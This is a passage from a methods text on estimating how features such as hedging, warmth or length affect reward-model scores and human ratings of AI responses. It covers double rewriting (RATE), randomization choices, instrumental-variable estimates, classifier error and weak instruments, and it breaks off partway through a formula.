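Rewriting in both directions is a useful check. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o why a reward model had scored one response above another, then added each proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, adding the feature raised the score 46% of the time and removing it lowered the score 44% of the time, but both happened only 36% of the time, so either the explanations or the rewrites were often wrong.

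### How RATE corrects for imperfect rewrites

*RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, ICML 2025) introduces a way to use imperfect rewrites. A model that rewrites a response also makes changes the researcher didn't ask for. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos whatever else it is asked to do, so comparing an original with its rewrite measures the effect of the feature plus the effect of correcting the typos.

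RATE's solution is to rewrite the rewrite, changing the feature back, and to compare the two rewritten texts with each other. Both have been through the rewriter, so neither has typos. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,d)$ be text $y$ rewritten so that the feature has value $d$, and let $R$ be the reward model's score (leaving out the prompt). For each response,

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } D_i = 1 \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } D_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

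The average of $\delta_i$ over all responses estimates the average effect of the feature. Averaging only over responses that originally had the feature estimates its average effect on those responses.

Three examples from the paper show how this works. The scores in the top row come from a different reward model, so scores should only be compared within a row.

| Text and feature | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
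|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review with typos; starts with a vowel | −7.6 (yes) | −5.6 (no) | −5.6 (yes) | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Casual post about video games; long | 0.117 (no) | 0.155 (yes) | 0.147 (no) | +0.038 | +0.007 |
| List of what a degree offers; positive | 0.107 (yes) | 0.039 (no) | 0.109 (yes) | +0.068 | +0.070 |

The reward model gives lower scores to reviews with typos, but with only one rewrite it appears to give lower scores to reviews that start with a vowel. The second rewrite reveals that typos are responsible.

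Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. They divide a text into the feature $D$, the properties $Z$ that the rewriter never alters (such as the topic), and the properties $\xi$ that it may alter (such as spelling).

1. After a rewrite, $\xi$ follows the same distribution whichever way the feature was changed.
2. The reward is a sum, $R = R_1(D,Z) + R_2(\xi)$, so the value of good spelling doesn't depend on the feature.

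For a response that has the feature, the expected value of $\delta_i$ is then

$$\big(R_1(1,Z) + E[R_2(\xi')]\big) - \big(R_1(0,Z) + E[R_2(\xi')]\big) = R_1(1,Z) - R_1(0,Z),$$

where $\xi'$ is what the rewriter leaves behind. A single rewrite would add an error of $R_2(\xi) - E[R_2(\xi')]$, the gap between the original's spelling and the rewriter's. For responses without the feature, the error has the opposite sign. In two groups of equal size with equally bad spelling, the errors would cancel in the overall average. They do not cancel if bad spelling is more common in one group, and that kind of correlation is the reason for using rewrites in the first place.

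The degree example in the table violates the first assumption. To make the list negative, the rewriter changed "able to" into "unable to", and the second rewrite changed it back. The change to the facts depended on the direction of the rewrite, so it did not cancel, and RATE attributes the whole difference to positive sentiment. Length is worrying for the same reason, because a rewriter usually adds material to lengthen a text and cuts material to shorten it.

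The researchers tested RATE in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. As they misspelled more of the words, the simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while RATE stayed near zero. In another test, the reward model was a sentiment classifier, which length should not affect. Using about 9,000 reviews, they varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. The simple comparison was very sensitive to the correlation between length and sentiment, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward, but RATE barely changed.

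On several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger estimates than RATE did for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller estimates for the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of simple comparisons. In the paper's eight randomly chosen examples of length rewrites, all of answers from an online forum, the average effect is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. The original answers score 0.116 on average. Eight texts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much the second rewrite can change the result.

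### What changes when people do the rating

Reber and colleagues built RATE for reward models, which give a text the same score every time, regardless of what they scored before. Human raters are less consistent, so a study that uses them needs many more ratings. A person who has already scored one rewrite will also recognize the other, so each rater should either see one version, chosen at random, or compare the two side by side.

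The assumption about rewrite errors is just as plausible when people do the rating, because it concerns the rewriter. But the assumption that the reward is a sum depends on who does the scoring, so it has to be justified separately for human raters. They might forgive typos in a warm message but not in a cold one. And on a seven-point scale, a response that already gets a 7 for its accuracy can't gain anything from warmth.

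RATE also assumes that every rewrite changes the feature. If some rewrites fail, or if raters don't perceive the change, the average difference between versions is an intention-to-treat effect. The random choice of version can then serve as an instrument for the feature if the other assumptions hold.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closest to using RATE with people. The researchers used RATE's double-rewriting procedure to make 100 pairs for each of five features, and three people judged each pair. The human majority chose the more flattering response about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. List formatting was much more strongly associated with human choices in these pairs than in ordinary preference data. The researchers suggest this may be because a feature is easier to notice when little else differs. A side-by-side comparison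 may therefore overstate how much a feature matters to someone reading a single response.

### Targeted rewrites as training data

Developers can also use rewrites to teach a reward model what to reward. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* does this with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it what to ignore, the researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant, so differences in style or length should earn nothing. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two predicted rewards, the loss for a tie is

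$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. Of the new pairs, the researchers keep those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

RewardBench checks how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that compares responses directly, Crome's accuracy on this benchmark was 87.8%, against 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method for reducing such biases. Most of the improvement over RRM was in safety (74.7% to 87.1%) and reasoning (87.3% to 94.4%). With a Bradley–Terry reward model, the average gain over RRM was only 2 points, and accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by 3.3 points. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. When Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked the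 best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22%, and the rest were ties.

These results are good evidence that targeted rewrites can make a reward model follow a chosen standard of quality. But they don't tell us about raters, because a language model picked the qualities that count and no people judged the rewritten pairs.

### Choosing what to randomize

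A researcher can randomly assign the change to single responses, turns in a conversation, whole conversations or users. Randomizing single responses gives the most precision per rating, because each rater contributes to both conditions, but one response can affect how a rater judges the next. For example, a neutral reply can seem cold after a warm one. When a researcher randomizes turns, each reply also affects what the user says next. Randomizing whole conversations avoids this, but a user can still carry an impression from one conversation to another.

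Randomizing users avoids all of these problems as long as users don't influence one another, and it can reveal effects that take time to develop. Kirk and colleagues assigned each person to one version of the model for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first conversation. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, a change that a study of single responses would have missed.

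The price is precision. If each user gives $m$ ratings, and two ratings by the same user have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

times what it would be with independent ratings. Kirk and colleagues collected 37,556 ratings of engagement from 1,996 people, or about 19 each. If $\rho$ were 0.3, those ratings would be worth about 5,900 independent ones.

Pairing responses within a prompt recovers some precision. The researcher generates a response with and without the change for every prompt, so hard and easy prompts are equally common in both conditions. If the ratings of the two versions have correlation $\rho$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.5$, pairing halves the number of ratings needed. The versions don't have to appear side by side, since different raters can score them.

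### Doses and wordings

A study with only two conditions can miss a peak between them. Kirk and colleagues used five levels of steering and found that people liked moderately relationship-seeking models best. The actual amount of a feature in the responses may differ a lot from the intended amount, as it did with the word caps, so the analysis should use the measured amount.

Researchers can also strengthen the design by writing several instructions for the same feature and assigning them at random. "Be warm", "write as you would to a friend" and "acknowledge how the user might feel" should all increase warmth, but each will probably have its own side effects. If the estimated effect per unit of warmth is similar across wordings, a side effect of one wording is less likely to explain the result. All the wordings could still share a side effect, such as flattery.

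### Keeping raters unaware of the condition

Raters have to be able to notice warmth, but they should not know that the study is about warmth or which responses the researcher tried to make warmer. Otherwise they may give the answers they think the researcher wants.

Some clues to a response's condition are easy to remove, such as a rewrite that opens with "Here is a warmer version". But if only one condition goes through a rewriter, its responses will also have a recognizable polish. RATE's double rewriting helps because both versions are rewritten. Raters also learn from repetition. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, most participants could judge at most three pairs per study, which left them little chance to spot a pattern. A researcher can ask raters at the end what they thought the study was testing. The people or models that measure the feature should not know the condition either.

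### Running a pilot

Rewriting responses costs much less than having people rate them, so it makes sense to check whether the change works before paying any raters. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, while most participants in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* earned $1 per submission.

The pilot should measure the feature in both conditions and estimate the difference. With 200 responses in each condition, a rise in the share of warm responses from 30% to 70%, as in the earlier example, would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The pilot should also measure length, accuracy, hedging and anything else raters might care about. Generating two ordinary responses to each prompt shows how much these vary by chance. (In deployed systems, this sampling randomness can itself provide a natural experiment.)

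A language model can do most of the measuring. For *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a model scored original and rewritten transcripts on qualities such as confidence and sentiment and flagged invented figures. But models can be poor judges of whether a rewrite preserves the meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one error in each of 80 passages, such as changing "often" to "always". When the rest of the passage stayed the same, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73. When another model had reworded everything around the error, it approved 60 of 77. In one case it described the change from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage anyway. With a short checklist of things to compare, including frequency and certainty, it approved only 1 of 78. A researcher can test a judge the same way, by planting errors and counting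 how many it catches.

The rewriter in that study was instructed to keep every claim and qualification, but 20 of the 24 rewrites reviewed had possible changes of meaning beyond the planted error.

Researchers should fix or discard a bad instruction during the pilot. Once the main study has begun, dropping the responses that failed to become warmer would undo the randomization, because the prompts left in the two conditions would no longer be comparable. If a response is unusable, for example because it breaks off halfway, researchers should drop both versions for that prompt.

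People still have to do some of the measuring, because raters may not notice a feature that a model detects. Before their main trials, Kirk and colleagues ran a pilot in which 297 participants rated conversations on six scales related to relationship-seeking, such as cold to warm, and three related to coherence. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with the strength of steering, but coherence showed no significant linear trend.

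## Computing the estimate, with a worked example

At the end of the main study, the researcher knows for each rating whether the model received the instruction, whether the response had the feature, and what score the rater gave. Computing the estimate from these data takes two subtractions and a division.

In an invented study of hedging, raters score 4,000 responses on a 10-point scale, one rating per response. For a randomly chosen half, the researcher had told the model to acknowledge uncertainty.

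| | No instruction | Instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that hedge | 20% | 70% | +50 points |
| Mean rating | 6.2 | 5.9 | −0.30 |

The intention-to-treat effect is −0.30 and the first stage is 0.50, so the instrumental-variable estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{5.9 - 6.2}{0.70 - 0.20} = \frac{-0.30}{0.50} = -0.60.$$

In the half of cases where the instruction determined whether the response hedged, hedging therefore cost an estimated 0.6 points.

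### Why the ratio is the effect among compliers

Under monotonicity, statisticians divide the cases into three kinds: always-takers, where the model hedges with or without the instruction; never-takers, where it hedges in neither condition; and compliers, where it hedges only when instructed.

Under the exclusion restriction, the potential ratings are simply $Y_i(0)$ and $Y_i(1)$, so the observed rating is $Y_i(0) + D_i\,[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)]$. Since the instruction is random, the difference in average ratings between the two conditions is

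$$E[Y_i \mid Z{=}1] - E[Y_i \mid Z{=}0] = E\big[(D_i(1) - D_i(0))\,(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0))\big].$$

$D_i(1) - D_i(0)$ is 0 for always-takers and never-takers, so they drop out, and it is 1 for compliers. The right-hand side is therefore the share of compliers times the average effect of hedging among them. The first stage, $E[D_i(1) - D_i(0)]$, is the share of compliers, so dividing by it leaves the average effect among compliers. Imbens and Angrist (1994) gave this proof and named the result in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*.

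The table shows groups that would produce the averages in the example.

| Group | Share | Mean rating without instruction | Mean rating with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | 5.08 (hedged) | 5.08 (hedged) |
| Compliers | 50% | 6.24 (not hedged) | 5.64 (hedged) |
| Never-takers | 30% | 6.88 (not hedged) | 6.88 (not hedged) |
| All | 100% | 6.20 | 5.90 |

When a response hedges under the instruction, the researcher can't tell whether it is an always-taker or a complier, but the hedging rates give each group's share. The 20% that hedge without the instruction are always-takers, the 30% that don't hedge with it are never-takers, and the remaining 50% are compliers.

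The ratings in the first and third rows are equal because of the exclusion restriction. As *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out, the data contain no information about the feature's effect in these two groups, since always-takers are never observed without it and never-takers never with it. The estimate of −0.60 applies to other responses only if hedging affects them similarly.

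Monotonicity matters because the calculation subtracts the effects for responses that the instruction moves in the wrong direction. Suppose the instruction adds hedging to 60% of responses, where hedging lowers the rating by 0.7 points, and removes it from 10%, where hedging had lowered the rating by 1.2 points. The hedging rates could still be 20% and 70%, and the intention-to-treat effect would still be $0.6 \times (-0.7) - 0.1 \times (-1.2) = -0.30$. The ratio would again be −0.60, which is a smaller penalty than in either group.

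### Comparing hedged and unhedged responses directly

Among the 2,000 uninstructed responses, those that hedge average 5.08 and those that don't average 6.48. These responses alone would suggest a hedging penalty of 1.4 points, more than twice the instrumental-variable estimate.

The comparison is misleading because the model hedges mostly on hard questions, where its answers are worse anyway. If hedging lowers ratings by 0.6 points on these questions too, the hedged responses would have averaged 5.68 without hedging. That is still 0.8 points below the average for the other responses, so more than half of the apparent penalty comes from the difficulty of the questions.

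Making the same comparison among instructed responses doesn't help. The hedged responses there are a mix of always-takers and compliers and average 5.48, while the unhedged ones are never-takers and average 6.88, so the gap is again 1.4 points.

### The margin of error

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2 within each condition. If the ratings are independent and the first stage is treated as exact, the standard error of the estimate is

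$$\frac{\sqrt{2^2/2000 + 2^2/2000}}{0.50} = \frac{0.063}{0.50} \approx 0.126.$$

The 95% interval is $-0.60 \pm 1.96 \times 0.126$, or about −0.85 to −0.35. The study is therefore good evidence of a penalty but leaves its size uncertain.

Imbens and Angrist also derive a formula that accounts for sampling error in the first stage by using the residual $\varepsilon_i = Y_i - \bar Y - \hat\beta(D_i - \bar D)$ in place of the rating. In the example it gives 0.123, slightly less than the simple calculation, because the errors in the numerator and denominator of the ratio partly cancel. If the instructed group happens to include more hedged responses than expected, its average rating will usually be lower.

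Dividing by 0.50 doubles the standard error as well as the effect. A study that could add or remove hedging exactly would have a standard error of 0.063 with the same number of ratings, so the instruction makes it necessary to collect four times as many for equal precision. (Very small first stages cause further problems.)

### Describing the compliers

The estimate is more useful if the researcher knows what kinds of prompts it applies to. Researchers can't identify individual compliers from one response each, but they can estimate the compliers' average characteristics. *Profiling compliers and non-compliers for instrumental-variable analysis* (Marbach and Hangartner, 2020) gives a simple method for doing this, and *Profiling Compliers in Instrumental Variables Designs* (Hangartner, Marbach and colleagues, 2021) adds formulas for the standard errors.

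The method starts with the average of some characteristic $X$ over all cases, such as whether the question is hard. It subtracts the contributions of the always-takers and never-takers, then divides by the share of compliers:

$$E[X \mid \text{complier}] = \frac{E[X] - p_a\,E[X \mid D{=}1, Z{=}0] - p_n\,E[X \mid D{=}0, Z{=}1]}{1 - p_a - p_n}.$$

Here $p_a$ and $p_n$ are the shares of always-takers and never-takers. Suppose that half of the questions in the hedging study are hard. Among uninstructed responses that hedge, three quarters answer hard questions, and among instructed responses that don't hedge, one sixth do. The share of hard questions among compliers is then

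$$\frac{0.50 - 0.20 \times 0.75 - 0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{6}}{0.50} = 0.60.$$

Complier questions are a little harder than average and much harder than the never-takers, so a developer who mainly cares about easy questions should be cautious about using the estimate.

This calculation doesn't use the ratings, so it doesn't depend on the exclusion restriction. It requires random assignment, monotonicity and a characteristic fixed before the instruction, such as the prompt's topic or the rater's experience. In a medical application, Hangartner and colleagues found that patients whose treatment depended on how readily their surgeon operated were much more likely to have sepsis than patients who would never have had surgery. Because sepsis changes how well surgery works, they warn against applying the estimate to all patients.

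Language models offer a more direct method that isn't available with patients. A researcher can run the same prompt many times with and without the instruction and count how often the response hedges. Because models choose their words partly at random, a prompt is often only partly a complier. If the instruction raises the chance of hedging on prompt $x$ from $p_0(x)$ to $p_1(x)$, and hedging has average effect $\tau(x)$ on that prompt regardless of the draw, the ratio equals

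$$\frac{E\big[(p_1(x) - p_0(x))\,\tau(x)\big]}{E\big[p_1(x) - p_0(x)\big]}.$$

A prompt on which hedging rises by 60 percentage points therefore counts three times as much as one on which it rises by 20. The repeated runs need no extra ratings, and they show which prompts, if any, are ones where the instruction reduces hedging. With 20 runs per condition, the change for a single prompt can have a standard error of 16 points, so the results are more reliable for groups of similar prompts.

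The researcher can also estimate the effect separately for different kinds of compliers. In the example, suppose the instruction raises hedging from 30% to 90% on hard questions and from 10% to 50% on easy ones. If ratings fall by 0.48 points on hard questions and 0.12 on easy ones, the estimates are −0.8 and −0.3. But the difference of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.27, so 4,000 ratings would be too few to establish that the penalty is larger on hard questions. *Two-stage least squares with treatment-covariate interactions for treatment effect heterogeneity* (2025) studies a regression version for characteristics with many values. Its target is the best straight-line summary of how the effect varies among compliers.

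### Two-stage least squares

Most researchers compute instrumental-variable estimates by two-stage least squares, which can include other variables. The first stage predicts the feature from the instruction and a set of covariates $X_i$, and the second regresses the rating on the predicted feature $\hat D_i$ and the same covariates:

$$D_i = \pi_0 + \pi_1 Z_i + \pi_2' X_i + u_i,$$
$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta \hat D_i + \gamma' X_i + e_i.$$

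Without covariates, the predicted value in the example is 0.2 for every uninstructed response and 0.7 for every instructed one. The second stage fits a line through the two groups' average ratings, 6.2 and 5.9, and its slope is −0.60, the same as the ratio. Software that does both stages together is best, because running the second as an ordinary regression gives the wrong standard error.

In a randomized study, covariates mainly improve precision. If question difficulty and the rater's usual generosity explain 30% of the variation in ratings, the standard error falls from 0.126 to about 0.106. The covariates must be things the instruction could not have changed, which rules out response length, because acknowledging uncertainty adds words to the response.

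Covariates can also change what the method estimates. Blandhol, Bonney and colleagues (2026) show in *When is TSLS Actually LATE?* that two-stage least squares with covariates generally can't be interpreted as estimating an average effect among compliers. In their numerical example, three equally common groups get the push with probabilities of 80%, 40% and 80%, and the regression includes the group as a single number (−1, 0 or 1). The estimate is then 9/7 of the effect among compliers minus 2/7 of the effect among always-takers, so it can have the wrong sign even when both effects have the same sign.

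This happens because a straight line can't describe how the probability of the push varies across the groups. Giving each group its own indicator solves the problem, but only one of the 99 economics papers that Blandhol and colleagues surveyed did the equivalent throughout. Studies of raters can avoid the problem more easily. If every prompt has the same chance of getting the instruction, the instruction is independent of the covariates, so no choice of covariates will cause this problem. A researcher who gives the instruction more often on some topics should include an indicator for each topic.

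Researchers sometimes balance the conditions within groups, for example by giving the model the instruction for exactly half the responses to hard questions and half of those to easy ones. *Improving Estimation Efficiency via Regression-Adjustment in Covariate-Adaptive Randomizations with Imperfect Compliance* (2022) shows that two-stage least squares with an indicator for each group still recovers the complier effect if every group has the same probability of assignment. In the hedging study, this gives $0.6 \times (-0.8) + 0.4 \times (-0.3) = -0.60$, as before.

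The result changes if the first stage lets the effect of the instruction differ by group while the second stage estimates a single effect of hedging. According to *When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?* (2020), this version weights each group by the variance of its first stage. With equal assignment probabilities, the weights are proportional to the square of the first stage, so hard questions get 69% of the weight instead of 60%, and the estimate becomes −0.65. Both estimates are valid weighted averages of the group effects, but only −0.60 is the average over all compliers.

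### Ratings that share a rater or a prompt

The standard error of 0.126 assumes 4,000 independent ratings, but ratings that share a rater or a prompt tend to be correlated. The usual solution is to cluster the standard errors by rater and by prompt. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if ratings $i$ and $j$ share a rater or a prompt (or are the same rating) and 0 otherwise. Without covariates, the estimated variance is

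$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,(Z_i - \bar Z)\,\varepsilon_i\,(Z_j - \bar Z)\,\varepsilon_j}{\big[\sum_i (Z_i - \bar Z)\,D_i\big]^2}.$$

If all $s_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$ were zero, this would reduce to the formula for independent ratings.

The effect of clustering depends on the design. Suppose 200 raters give 20 ratings each, and each rater sees responses from only one condition. If two ratings by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ times as large as it would be with independent ratings. The standard error rises to about 0.215, and the 95% interval widens to between −1.02 and −0.18.

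If each rater instead sees both conditions in a random order, pairs of ratings from different conditions have a negative sign in the formula and offset the pairs from the same condition. Clustering by rater then makes little difference unless raters differ in how they value hedging. The same is true of clustering by prompt when prompts appear in both conditions.

Several people may also rate the same response, which is always in one condition. If four people rate each of 1,000 responses and ratings of the same response have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the estimate is 1.9 times what it would be with 4,000 independent ratings. Collecting more ratings of the same responses therefore helps less than collecting ratings of new responses. Having few prompts causes similar problems. A study with 4,000 ratings but only 20 prompts provides little evidence about other prompts, and clustered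 standard errors are unreliable with so few clusters, often too small.

### Features that vary in amount

Many features vary by degree, such as the number of hedges in a response or its length. The researcher can still divide the difference in ratings by the difference in the average amount of the feature, which gives an effect per hedge or per hundred words.

Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, work out what this ratio measures when the effect isn't a straight line. Let $S_i(1)$ and $S_i(0)$ be the number of hedges with and without the instruction, and let $Y_i(j)$ now be the rating with $j$ hedges. If the instruction never reduces the number of hedges, the ratio is

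$$\sum_j w_j\,E\big[Y_i(j) - Y_i(j-1) \mid S_i(1) \ge j > S_i(0)\big], \qquad w_j = \frac{P(S_i(1) \ge j > S_i(0))}{\sum_k P(S_i(1) \ge k > S_i(0))}.$$

This is a weighted average of the effects of the first hedge, the second hedge and so on. Each step's weight is proportional to the share of responses that the instruction pushes across it, which the researcher can estimate from the distributions of hedge counts in the two conditions. Suppose the counts in the hedging study are as follows.

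| Responses with at least | No instruction | Instruction | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hedge | 20% | 70% | 50 points | 50% |
| 2 hedges | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 30% |
| 3 hedges | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 20% |

If no response has more than three hedges, the average rises from 0.35 to 1.35, so the first stage is exactly one hedge and the estimate is −0.30 points per hedge.

The earlier estimate of −0.60 used the same ratings but recorded only whether a response hedged at all. It attributes the whole drop in ratings to the 50% of responses that went from no hedges to at least one, though some of the drop may come from second and third hedges. Angrist and Imbens show that coding an amount as yes or no inflates the estimate relative to the average effect per unit. Here the factor is $1.00 / 0.50 = 2$. The yes-or-no version can also violate the exclusion restriction, because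 the instruction might add hedges to an always-taker that already had one.

The table of weights also provides a check on monotonicity, the assumption that the instruction never reduces the number of hedges. Under this assumption, the share of responses with at least $j$ hedges can't be lower in the instructed condition for any $j$, so a clearly lower share would refute it.

In their own application, Angrist and Imbens used season of birth as an instrument for schooling, because American men born early in the year could legally leave school at an earlier grade. In the 1970 census, men born in the first quarter had 0.176 fewer years of schooling than men born in the fourth and earned about 0.9% less per week, which implies a return of 5.3% per year of school. Most of the weight was on grades 8 to 12, so this figure is weak evidence about the value of university. Similarly, if an instruction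 mostly turns 100-word answers into 200-word ones, the estimate applies to short answers, and raters may value going from 800 words to 900 differently.

### Choices between two responses

If raters choose between responses instead of scoring them, the simplest design is to show each rater two responses to the same prompt in random order, one written with the instruction and one without. The outcome is 1 if the rater prefers the response written with the instruction, 0 if the rater prefers the other, and 1/2 if they tie.

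For always-takers, both responses hedge, and for never-takers, neither does. Under the exclusion restriction, the instructed response should win half the time in both groups. Any departure from 50% must come from the compliers, so the probability that a hedged response beats an unhedged one among compliers is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{P(\text{instructed response wins}) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\text{first stage}}.$$

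Suppose the instructed response wins 46% of 2,000 comparisons and the first stage is again 0.50. Among compliers, the hedged response would win $0.50 - 0.04/0.50 = 42\%$ of the time. If the choices are independent, the 95% interval is about 38% to 46%.

Assigning the instruction to each response separately is less efficient. In half of the pairs, both responses or neither would come from the instructed model, and these pairs provide no information about the instruction.

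This calculation gives a win rate, and converting it to the hidden scores of the Bradley–Terry model takes some care. A win rate of 42% corresponds to a score difference of −0.32 logits. Dividing the logit of 46% by the first stage gives the same answer to two decimal places, but only because both rates are near 50%. If the instructed response won 30% of the time, dividing the difference in win rates would give 10% among compliers, while dividing the logits would give 16%. The 10% figure is the correct average win rate under the assumptions above. Using the predicted feature from a first stage in a logistic regression has a similar problem, because the two-stage method is generally valid only when the second stage is linear.

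### Errors in the feature classifier

So far, the example has assumed that the researcher knows which responses hedge. In practice a language model or other automatic classifier usually decides, and it makes mistakes. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, meaning that it flags 90% of hedged responses and correctly passes 90% of the others. The measured rates of hedging are then

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26.$$

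With the classifier, the measured first stage is 0.40 instead of 0.50, so the estimate becomes $-0.30/0.40 = -0.75$, which overstates the penalty by a quarter.

In general, if the error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured first stage is the true one times (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.8, so the ratio is too large by a factor of $1/0.8$. Yanagi (2018) derives this result in *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* and notes that a test of whether the effect is zero remains valid, since inflating zero still gives zero. Measurement error inflates the estimate here, whereas in an ordinary regression it usually shrinks estimates.

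Even a highly accurate classifier can bias the estimate substantially when a feature is rare. If only 2% of responses contain an apology, a classifier that misses half of the apologies and makes no other mistakes is 99% accurate, but it halves the first stage and doubles the estimate. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) cites similar findings for ordinary regressions, in which error rates below 1% caused substantial bias.

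The classifier's error rates may also depend on the instruction. A model told to acknowledge uncertainty may use stock phrases that are easy to detect, while its spontaneous hedges are subtler. If the classifier catches 95% of the hedged responses in the instructed condition but only half of those in the uninstructed condition, and never flags an unhedged response, the measured first stage is $0.665 - 0.10 = 0.565$. The estimate is then −0.53, which is too close to zero.

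If the classifier's errors don't depend on the instruction, the researcher can bound the effect without knowing the error rates. Ura (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Mismeasured Endogenous Treatment*, shows that the effect among compliers lies between the intention-to-treat effect and the measured ratio. In the example, the true penalty must be between 0.30 and 0.75 points, apart from sampling error. These bounds hold even if the classifier makes more mistakes on responses that raters dislike.

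To get a single number, the researcher can have people label a random sample of responses from each condition. The correction is the human hedging rate minus the classifier's rate in that sample, and it is added to the classifier's overall rate. In the example, the corrections would be +4 points with the instruction and −6 points without it, which would restore the first stage of 0.50. With 200 labeled responses per condition, the correction would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the standard error of the final estimate would rise only from 0.126 to about 0.132. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using the classifier's probabilities, instead of only its yes-or-no labels, can make human-corrected estimates more efficient. If the human labels are also unreliable, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers a correction that uses three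 or more imperfect labels for each item.

People should label responses that the classifier passed as well as those it flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows why, using 35,618 job postings that a language model had labeled as remote or not. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs, so checking only the flagged postings would have made it look very accurate. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. An ordinary regression on these labels gave a pay premium for remote work of about 9%, while the corrected estimate was about 15%. Farahat also found signs that a person who could see the salary labeled postings differently, so people labeling responses should not see the ratings.

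Errors like these affect an instrumental-variable estimate less. The classifier is used only in the first stage, so the estimate depends on how many responses it gets wrong in each condition but not on which ones. Which ones it gets wrong does matter for the direct comparison of hedged with unhedged responses and for the profile of the compliers. If the classifier tends to miss hedges in answers to hard questions, for example, the profile will show the wrong number of hard questions among the compliers.

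## When the random change moves the feature too little

In the hedging study, the instruction raised the share of responses that hedge from 20% to 70%. Suppose it had raised the share only to 23%. If hedging still lowers ratings by 0.6 points among compliers, the expected difference in average ratings shrinks from 0.30 to 0.018 points, but its standard error is still 0.063. The estimate divides this difference by 0.03 instead of 0.50, so the estimate's standard error is about 2.1 points and its 95% interval spans about eight points on a 10-point scale. Matching the original precision would take $(0.50/0.03)^2 \approx 280$ times as many ratings, or about 1.1 million.

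Statisticians call an instrument weak when its first stage is small relative to its sampling error. The usual measure for a single instrument is the F statistic, the square of the first stage divided by its standard error:

$$F = \left(\frac{0.23 - 0.20}{\sqrt{(0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.23 \times 0.77)/2000}}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.030}{0.013}\right)^2 \approx 5.3.$$

In the original study, F is about 1,350.

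The usual standard error also becomes unreliable, because it assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. A ratio follows one only if its denominator stays well away from zero. Here the denominator is the measured first stage, which could easily be anything from 0.005 to 0.055. If the ratings differ by −0.08, which is about one standard error below the expected value, the estimate is −16 at one end of that range and −1.5 at the other. In about one study in a hundred, the instructed responses would happen to hedge less than the others, and the estimate would change sign. Resampling the data with the bootstrap doesn't solve this. Andrews, Stock and Sun (2018) explain in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression* that the bootstrap starts from the estimated first stage, which is never exactly zero, so it misstates how informative the data are.

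### Bias toward the confounded comparison

Random assignment balances the two conditions only on average. By chance, the instructed half may contain a few more hard questions, which lead to both more hedging and lower ratings. These imbalances hardly matter when the instruction has a large effect on hedging, but when it has no effect, they are the only source of differences between the conditions, so the estimate centers on the confounded association between hedging and ratings.

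Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, work out how fast this bias disappears with a single instrument. If the true first stage is $t$ standard errors from zero, the median estimate retains at most this fraction of the confounding bias:

$$\frac{\phi(t)}{t\,[\Phi(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}] + \phi(t)},$$

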